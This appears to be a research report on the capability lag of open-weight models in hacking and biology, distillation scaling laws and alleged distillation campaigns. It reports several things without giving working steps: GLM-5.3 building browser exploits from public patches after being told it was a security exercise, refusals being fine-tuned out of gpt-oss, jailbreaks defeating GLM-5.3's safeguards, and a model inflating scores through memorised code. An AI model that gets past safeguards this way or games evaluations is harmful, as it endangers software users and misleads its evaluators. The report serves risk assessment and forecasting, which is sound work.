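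DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline lag of four to seven months is therefore too short for V4 Pro on this network. AISI puts less weight on the long attacks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

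In 2025 AISI ran similar tests internally on open-weight models released between January and September, and found them 6 to 10 months behind closed models. The lag has since shrunk on AISI's tests, but the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026. That month, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

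The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' list prices. A full-length attack on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker could run it more than 40 times for the same price. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so real costs may differ.

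AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, because nobody is defending them and setting off an alert carries no penalty.

### How other measurements compare

CAISI reached the same four-month figure for GLM-5.2 with two other tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how much control over the program the model can gain from each. The other test was a set of difficult security puzzles.

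| Model | ExploitBench | Security puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

CAISI switched off the external safeguards on the three closed models, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them. All three were well ahead of GLM-5.2, even though it matched the February frontier.

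Later in July 2026 the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in that comparison. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network it averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

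In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of the lag based on a version of its capabilities index built for hacking. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months the institutes found on short tasks and close to AISI's result on the simulated network.

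Epoch's estimate differs from AISI's and CAISI's by more than it appears to. Counting back Epoch's six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release in late August puts it level with the closed models of late January or February 2026, which is about where AISI and CAISI had already placed the older GLM-5.2. Yet GLM-5.3 is clearly better at hacking. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. Either Epoch's index is harder on open-weight models, or Epoch counts the lag up to its publication date in mid-October. Counting back from October would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March or April, which fits the other results better.

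Tests by companies give a wider range. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Axios reported, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but lower than both on ExploitBench. By the CyberGym measure, there was no lag.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that require a chain of dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

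Irregular also found that memorization can inflate scores on tests built on public code. When it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code memorized during training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what was changed. Closed models do this too, so memorization distorts the measured lag only if one side has memorized more. It may still help explain why results on known vulnerabilities look so much better than results on unfamiliar networks.

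A separate 2026 study measured hacking ability by how long human professionals need for the tasks a model can do. It put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The main estimates are:

| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
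| CAISI, hacking scale | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular, multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | up to about 8 months |

The lag in hacking is most likely four to five months for short, self-contained tasks and about seven months for long attacks. The longer figure matters more for forecasting serious harm because long attacks do more damage. Both figures describe past lags, and open-weight models may take longer to match the newest closed models.

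### Turning security fixes into attacks

A lag in months doesn't measure what an attacker could do once it ends. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to test one possibility, an attack on Firefox. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a security fix when its developers publish the code, which may be days before users receive the update. In this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker may be able to find the flaw by reading the fix.

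In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have read files and stolen passwords from a user who visited a malicious page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

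The $1,000 excludes the cost of building a realistic test environment and running early experiments, which brought the total for Firefox above $100,000. An attacker would pay most of that only once. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. None of the hosting companies, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the researchers had described to the model as a security exercise.

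Closed models could do this kind of work earlier. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The two success rates are not comparable, because Epoch's researchers needed only one successful attack per version and could choose among that version's fixes. But GLM-5.3's weights were published less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

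Defenders made some use of those months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers before then. Once capable weights are public, defenders of open-source software have only the days between publishing a fix and delivering it. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, and GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

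Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to move them from test versions to the public release faster. This is easier for a browser, which updates itself, than for a hospital with old equipment. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems during an attack. The safety researcher Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Ament and colleagues take no position on whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

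Defenders may also find out late that the lag has ended. Fasano and colleagues published their warning about GLM-5.3 a month after its weights came out, and Epoch's experiments appeared a month after that.

### Biology

The evidence on biology is much thinner. Evaluators can test whether a cyberattack works in a simulated network, but they can't safely let a novice try to make a pathogen, so they mostly rely on written questions about laboratory work.

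Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assumed an attacker who had good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology problems with access to a web browser.

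OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3, its closed model from April 2025, that did not refuse requests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. Both models were still far worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

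These results suggest a lag of about four months, or slightly more, on written biology questions. That is an inference from one model, which its developer tested before deciding to release it. The comparison also favors gpt-oss, because OpenAI gave it extra biology training that o3 did not get. The rival open-weight models did not get this training either, so the study underestimates how capable an attacker could make them.

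The study also doesn't establish when the proliferation window for biology ends. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model released in July 2025, as having reached its "High" threshold, so by OpenAI's standard the window had opened by then. Even the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below that threshold, but Wallace and colleagues warned that small open-weight models might reach it if progress continued.

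In 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions. The model refused fewer of them than American models did and answered in more detail, though it refused more often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count as much as a correct one. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the lag in biological ability or to determine whether any open-weight model of 2026 has crossed a threshold.

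A forecaster could fall back on the general lag as an estimate for biology, but should put a wide margin of error around it. The hacking results show that a single skill can be months ahead of the average, and written tests don't measure the practical laboratory skill that a novice would also need.

### Why open-weight models reach a threshold sooner

An open-weight model can become dangerous at a lower score than a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, explains why. A developer can assess a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, since that is how customers will use it. For an open-weight model, the developer has to consider the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model after changing its weights.

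The simplest change is to remove the refusals. On one of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the human expert baseline of 20%. The released model's score therefore did not show how well it could do after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues point out that only one capable group has to do this work, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

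Further training can also add skill, though how much varies greatly. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss a better hacker, the model improved only slightly, within the margin of error. It had never refused hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor general habits such as wasting time or giving up too early. Z.ai gained far more between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which it released only two months apart. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, both have the same base model, and the company attributes all the improvement to further training. Few attackers have Z.ai's expertise or computing power, so its result is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

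If we know how much an attacker's training can add to a released model, we can easily calculate the effect on a forecast. Suppose it adds u points on some scale of dangerous skill, and the best open-weight models gain g points a year. Open-weight models then become dangerous u/g years before their scores at release reach the threshold. If u is 5 and g is 15 (both invented), that is four months, as long as the entire hacking lag that AISI measured on short tasks.

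Users sometimes trick closed models into answering, so the thresholds for these models also need a margin, though probably a smaller one. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and none of these techniques worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but AISI and CAISI also met little resistance from open-weight models in their hacking tests.

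Developers can make a dangerous skill harder to restore by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, and much better than training a finished model to forget the material. Other researchers have reversed that kind of forgetting by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. But the filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and found no clear drop in the model's biological ability.

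Hardware is another obstacle, because the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run and even more to retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups for now.

Some developers argue that a release adds little risk if a comparable open-weight model already exists. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still cross a dangerous threshold without any one looking like a large step.

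## How much can a smaller or weaker model learn from a stronger one?

How much a student model gains from distillation depends on its size, how much training it gets and how far ahead its teacher is. A stronger teacher produces a stronger student up to a point, beyond which a still stronger teacher adds nothing or even makes the student worse. This effect, called the capacity gap, limits small models far more than large ones, so it affects when a capability reaches cheap hardware more than when it first reaches an open-weight model.

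### An early rule about size

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for a way to choose a teacher without testing many candidates. They took two families of language models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and cut each model down to several smaller sizes by removing the parts that contributed least to its predictions. They then trained each smaller model to match the full model's probabilities. For a student of a given size, results improved as the teacher grew, levelled off and then got worse. The best teacher had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student.

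A test with larger models showed the same pattern. A student with 3 billion parameters (3B) did better with the 7B version of Meta's Llama 2 as its teacher than with the stronger 13B version. On a reading test, it scored 22.5 with the 7B teacher and 18.9 with the 13B one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 28.5% and 26.8%, but that difference means little because guessing gives 25%. Zhang and colleagues made the student by cutting down its teacher, so they had to remove more of the 13B model, which may explain some of the lower scores.

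### The distillation scaling law

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that predicts how good a student will be before training. The measure of performance is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

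Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs, six fixed teachers taught students of many sizes. In another, students of fixed sizes learned from teachers that split the same computing budget in different ways, some of them large and briefly trained, others small and trained for longer. Every student learned only from its teacher's full probabilities. The resulting law is

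L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's loss, N_S the number of parameters in the student and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other letters are positive constants, which Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results.

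| Part of the formula | What it does |
|---|---|
| L_T | Sets the starting point: a student inherits its teacher's loss |
| (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ | Adds a penalty for imperfect imitation, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens |
| L_T^(−c₀) | Makes that penalty grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate |
| [1 + …]^(−c₁f₁) | Nearly removes the penalty when the teacher is much weaker than the student, and leaves it whole when the teacher is much stronger |

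The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. It always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss, L_T, so it cannot predict a student that beats its teacher, although Busbridge and colleagues observed some that did.

The formula does not include the teacher's size or training data. When Busbridge and colleagues plotted each student's loss against its teacher's loss, large teachers trained briefly and small teachers trained for a long time fell on the same smooth curve. A student receives only probabilities from its teacher, so two teachers whose probabilities are equally good should teach about equally well, even if their size and training differ.

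### When a better teacher hurts

Improving the teacher lowers L_T but raises the penalty for imperfect imitation, and the student's loss depends on which changes more. If the teacher is far ahead, the factor in square brackets is close to 1. Writing K for the part that depends on the student's size and training, the law then shortens to

L_S ≈ L_T + K / L_T^c₀

Suppose c₀ is 2, and compare a small student with K = 4 and a larger one with K = 1 (these numbers are invented).

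| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.14 | 2.66 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1.6 | 3.16 | 1.99 |

Improving the teacher from 2.5 to 2.0 helps both students. Improving it further to 1.6 still helps the larger student but makes the smaller one slightly worse than it was with the weakest teacher. In the real experiments, too, the students' predictions differed more from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

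The earlier rule about size is a special case of this law. Under the law, the ideal teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size. If every teacher has had the ideal amount of training for its size, a lower loss always means a larger model, and the ideal teacher grows in proportion to the student, as Zhang and colleagues found. But K depends on training as well as size. A 3B student that does best with a weaker teacher after a short training run can benefit from a stronger one after a long run, so no fixed ratio of teacher size to student size sets the limit.

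### When distillation stops paying

Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on the same budget. Distillation gave the better model with a modest number of tokens, but ordinary training always caught up given enough tokens or computing power. With unlimited data, a model trained on real text reaches the lowest loss its size allows. A distilled model matches that loss only with the ideal teacher, and otherwise does somewhat worse. The budget at which ordinary training catches up rises with the student's size, so a larger student can benefit from a teacher up to a larger budget.

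Distillation is also worthwhile only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to make one student, it is better to train the student directly. A developer who queries another company's model meets this condition, because that company has already paid to train the teacher.

Loss on web text is only a stand-in for the abilities forecasters care about. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7B student with each of 24 teachers and tested it on 15 sets of questions as well as on text. On text like the training data, the student's improvement followed the teacher's loss. On the questions, it also depended on the teacher's size. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, a 1.7B teacher raised the student's accuracy by an average of 4.3%, while a much stronger 8B teacher raised it by only 2.8%.

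These differences are small and the question scores are noisy. The student still did better with the 8B teacher than with no teacher, so in this experiment the capacity gap reduced the benefit of distillation but didn't eliminate it. Lu and Liu had the student learn partly from real text and partly from the teacher, and adjusted the mixture for each teacher-student pair. With only a fifth of the weight on the teacher, even a 0.7B teacher with less training than the student raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%. Relying on the teacher alone, as Busbridge and colleagues did, generally gave worse results.

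### What R1's students learned

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and another model can train on those steps as ordinary text. DeepSeek fine-tuned much smaller models on the output of R1, its open-weight reasoning model with 671B parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports R1's scores on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, and MATH-500, an easier set of contest problems. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects the smaller models' scores.

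| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671B | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Student | 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Student | 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Student | 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Student | 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% |

The largest student in the table is about a twentieth of R1's size and reached 91% of R1's score on AIME. The smallest reached 36%. On MATH-500 even the smallest reached 86%, so being small lowers a student's scores mainly on hard problems. The two smallest students also had an advantage, because DeepSeek built them from models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. A small student would probably do worse in a subject where no such model exists.

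By the 2.5-times rule, the best teacher for a 32B student would have about 80B parameters. R1 is more than eight times that size and was still a very useful teacher, though DeepSeek might have got an even better student by using a smaller teacher.

Distillation from R1 improved a small model more than reinforcement learning without a teacher did. When DeepSeek trained the same 32B base model by reinforcement learning alone, it scored 47.0% on AIME. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that the distilled model averaged 71.6 across several benchmarks, compared with 58.5 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24B model and found a much smaller advantage for distillation, 60.7 against 58.9. The benefit therefore varies a great deal, and two cases are too few to show what it depends on.

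A student model can keep improving after distillation if it is trained further. By May 2025, other groups had done this to DeepSeek's students with reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists a 32B model that reached 79.7% on AIME this way, practically level with R1. A 7B model rose from 55.5% to 69.8%, and a 1.5B model rose from 28.9% to 43.1%, still far behind the larger two.

### Small students and long reasoning

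Li, Yue and colleagues (2025, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*) studied how large a student model must be to benefit from a strong teacher. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each student's scores on five tests. They compared long, self-correcting solutions from a reasoning model with short, plain ones, and solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table gives the difference in points for the students from Alibaba's Qwen family. A positive number means the student did better with the long solutions or the larger teacher.

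| Student | Long solutions minus short | 72B teacher minus 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Students begin to learn more from long solutions than from short ones somewhere between 3B and 7B parameters, and more from a larger teacher than from a smaller one at around 3B. Students from Meta's Llama family showed a similar pattern. Small students did better with a mix of training examples. A 3B student averaged 40.3 when trained on long solutions, 43.4 on short ones, and 45.9 when a fifth of its examples were long and the rest short.

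These results seem to conflict with DeepSeek's, whose 1.5B student learned from very long solutions and still scored 83.9% on MATH-500. When Li and colleagues trained a 3B model on solutions from DeepSeek's 32B student, it scored only 50.7% on a closely related test. The most likely explanation is the amount of training. DeepSeek used far more examples, and under the scaling law a student with more training can benefit from a stronger teacher.

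*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) supports this. It compares DeepSeek's students with models of the same sizes that other researchers had trained on a small, carefully chosen set of long solutions. At 32B parameters, the model trained on the small set scored 87% on a mathematics test, close to the 91% scored by DeepSeek's student. At 1.5B, the scores were 43% and 82%. DeepSeek's 1.5B student started from a model specialised in mathematics, which accounts for part of that gap, since Li and colleagues found that small models of this kind learned better from strong teachers than general ones did.

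### Copying the style without the ability

Li and colleagues also checked which tokens became more likely after training. Most were stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student model can quickly pick up the mannerisms of careful reasoning, which can make distillation look more successful than it is.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5B to 13B parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using tens of thousands of conversations that people had shared. Crowd workers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. Their answers had ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but were often wrong. Training on more conversations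 did not help, but starting with a larger model did.

The same researchers had much more success with a narrow target. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers like those in one test of factual knowledge. A model trained on these improved sharply on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. This matters for dangerous capabilities because someone who wants a hacking model does not need to reproduce everything else its teacher can do. But answering factual questions is very different from running an attack, so the comparison shows only that narrow imitation is easier than broad imitation.

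"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (Gudibande et al., 2023) was too pessimistic as a forecast, though its reasoning still looks correct. It argued that a small amount of imitation data cannot make up for a weak starting model, and that imitation can be useful when the starting model is strong enough. Developers now start from much stronger models than those available in early 2023. Teachers such as R1 also provide their reasoning steps as well as their answers, which gives a student a method to learn.

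### When the teacher corrects the student's own attempts

All the students of reasoning models described so far trained on finished solutions. In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead scores every token of the student's own attempt. The basic score is

r = log p_T − log p_S

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token. Suppose a student writes a minus sign to which it had given a probability of 40%, and the teacher gives it 5%. The score is log(0.05/0.40) ≈ −2.1, and training makes the student less likely to write a minus sign there. If the teacher had given it 80%, the score would be +0.7 and training would reinforce the choice.

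Song and Zheng describe two weaknesses of this method. From a bad score, the student learns to avoid a token but not which one would have been better. And even a capable teacher may give poor guidance if it has to continue from a badly mistaken attempt.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen models of five sizes, from 0.5B to 14B, into mathematics teachers, then paired every teacher with a student of every size. The 14B student scored 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. The 0.5B student scored highest with the 3B teacher, at 40.8%, and fell to 39.0% with the 7B teacher and 37.7% with the 14B teacher. Correcting the student's own attempts therefore did not remove the capacity gap for the smallest student, but the gap lowered its score by only about three points.

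The best results fit a simple formula:

student's error ≈ 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (teacher's error)^0.95

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters. N_T is capped at N_S because making the teacher larger than the student brought little further benefit. For a 7B student and a 1.5B teacher that gets 63.6% of problems right (an error of 0.364), the formula gives a student error of about 0.23, or 77% correct, compared with the 77.5% that Bao and colleagues measured.

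The power of N_T is positive, so of two teachers with the same score, the larger one is worse. To check this, Bao and colleagues stopped training a 3B teacher early, when it scored 66.0%, slightly better than the finished 1.5B teacher. The 7B student reached only 73.8% with it. Busbridge and colleagues found instead that a teacher's size makes no difference once its loss is known, but they studied how well models predict web text, while Bao and colleagues studied how well they solve mathematics problems.

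Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student ended up better than its teacher. Copying finished solutions worked badly in these cases. The 14B student scored 28 points lower when trained only on the 0.5B teacher's solutions than with on-policy distillation. When the student briefly copied solutions before on-policy distillation, it fell to about the teacher's level and finished 19 points lower than it did without the copying. When the teacher and student were the same size, copying alone and on-policy distillation differed by less than a point. Bao and colleagues did not run this comparison with teachers larger than the student, so their work doesn't show how much on-policy distillation would help a small model with a strong teacher.

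### What carries over to a closed teacher

The scaling law cannot predict how much a developer would gain from querying a closed model. Busbridge and colleagues gave their students the teacher's full probabilities, but a closed service generally returns only text. An outsider cannot use that text to measure the teacher's loss, which the formula requires. Busbridge and colleagues also trained their students from scratch, whereas a developer copying a closed model normally fine-tunes a model that already has broad knowledge. A closed model may also have skills from reinforcement learning that no amount of ordinary web text would supply, so the budget at which ordinary training catches up with distillation does not apply either.

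The general pattern probably carries over. Li and colleagues used only text and still found the capacity gap in small students, although Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the gap might matter less when the student gets only text, because text holds much less of the teacher's knowledge.

For a follower with a trillion-parameter model, the gap between teacher and student is unlikely to matter much. In Li's and Bao's main comparisons, which used fully trained teachers, only students with 3B parameters or fewer did worse with a larger teacher, and the largest students gained from the largest teachers tested. Bigger students can also do worse with a higher-scoring teacher, as the 7B student did with the 3B teacher whose training Bao and colleagues had cut short, so a follower still has to choose its teacher carefully. No study here tested students with close to a trillion parameters,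 and a closed teacher might be much further ahead of a follower than these teachers were of their students. Still, the strength of the follower's base model, the number of answers it can collect and its computing power are more likely to limit it.

The form of on-policy distillation that Bao and colleagues tested needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Anyone can compute these probabilities if the teacher has open weights. The method therefore helps most after a capability has reached an open-weight model, when developers try to fit it into a smaller one.

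### From open weights to cheap hardware

Two delays separate a new closed model from an equivalent on a home computer. The first lasts until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model of any size, and the second lasts until a model small enough for cheap hardware matches it. The capacity gap mainly affects the second delay, because the student has to be small. Restricting access to closed models cannot lengthen that delay much, because the student can learn from the open-weight model, which anyone can download.

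Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months for frontier performance to reach a single gaming card covers both delays together. It averages the distance between two trend lines, one for the best models overall and one for the best models that fit on the card:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
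| LM Arena, votes by users comparing answers | 12.4 months |

The longest lag comes from the only measure that doesn't use a fixed list of questions, which fits Epoch's warning that developers tune small models to benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch put the lag for open-weight models of any size at around three months. Subtracting that from the lags for small models leaves roughly three to nine months for the second delay. The estimate is crude because the two figures come from different tests and methods.

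R1 offers a more direct check. Its 32B student, which fits on the card, came out with it in January 2025. In Epoch's data, the student scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, the same as OpenAI's closed o1-mini had scored a little over four months earlier. R1 scored 71.5%. The first model in Epoch's list that fit on the card and beat that score was LG's EXAONE 4.0, which scored 74% in mid-July, nearly six months after R1. On AIME, the 32B student with extra reinforcement learning had matched R1 by May. Most of R1's ability was therefore available on cheap hardware immediately, and the rest took four to six months.

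The delay may be longer for tasks that take many steps, such as the simulated network attacks on which open-weight models already lag most. Small student models lost the most on hard problems, and long tasks also use more memory. Epoch calculated that a 32 GB card can hold a model of about 40B parameters with roughly 8,000 tokens of context. By the same arithmetic, only about 25B parameters fit with 20,000 tokens, a typical length for one answer from a reasoning model in 2025. A more memory-efficient design could recover some of that space.

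Better small models have mattered more than better hardware on at least one kind of machine. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The article calls this a 4.7-fold increase in intelligence. Such ratios are meaningless on a scale built from test scores, but the improvement is still large. It came from progress across the whole field, and the figures do not show how much of it was due to distillation.

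Small models may take longer to match GLM-5.2 than they took to match R1. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model running on a single gaming card to match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, about three times as long as small models took to match R1 on science questions. Osman works on local AI and has a commercial interest in it.

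## How many queries, tokens and chips does distillation need?

A developer can give a good base model much of a reasoning model's skill by training it on about a million of the reasoning model's answers. This takes far less than one percent of the computing power that went into DeepSeek-R1. American companies have alleged distillation campaigns many times larger, but training on everything those campaigns collected would still have taken little computing power compared with building a base model or with the reinforcement learning that follows.

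### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's smaller students on about 800,000 worked examples. Epoch AI estimates that these came to 4 billion tokens in all, using an average of about 5,000 tokens per example from DeepSeek's paper. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, credits Epoch with a figure of 6.4 billion, or 8,000 tokens per example, in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). The lower estimate has better support because its average comes from DeepSeek's paper.

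Other developers use sets of a similar size or somewhat larger. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts. The set for Olmo 3, a fully open model that Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens. A narrow skill can take far fewer examples. Gudibande and colleagues used about 6,000 to imitate ChatGPT on a single test.

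These figures count only the examples that developers kept. If half of a teacher's answers fail a check, a million good examples take two million queries.

### What the companies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one request and the model's reply, though Anthropic did not define the term. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the firms through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms.

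Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter that Reuters covered in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The company attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

Google's published figure is much smaller, at more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models in one campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

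On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of involvement in a distillation attack. OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and it published no evidence for that link.

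| Accuser | Accused | Requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million | about 24,000 across MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | |
| Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Google | Not named | over 100,000 | Not given |
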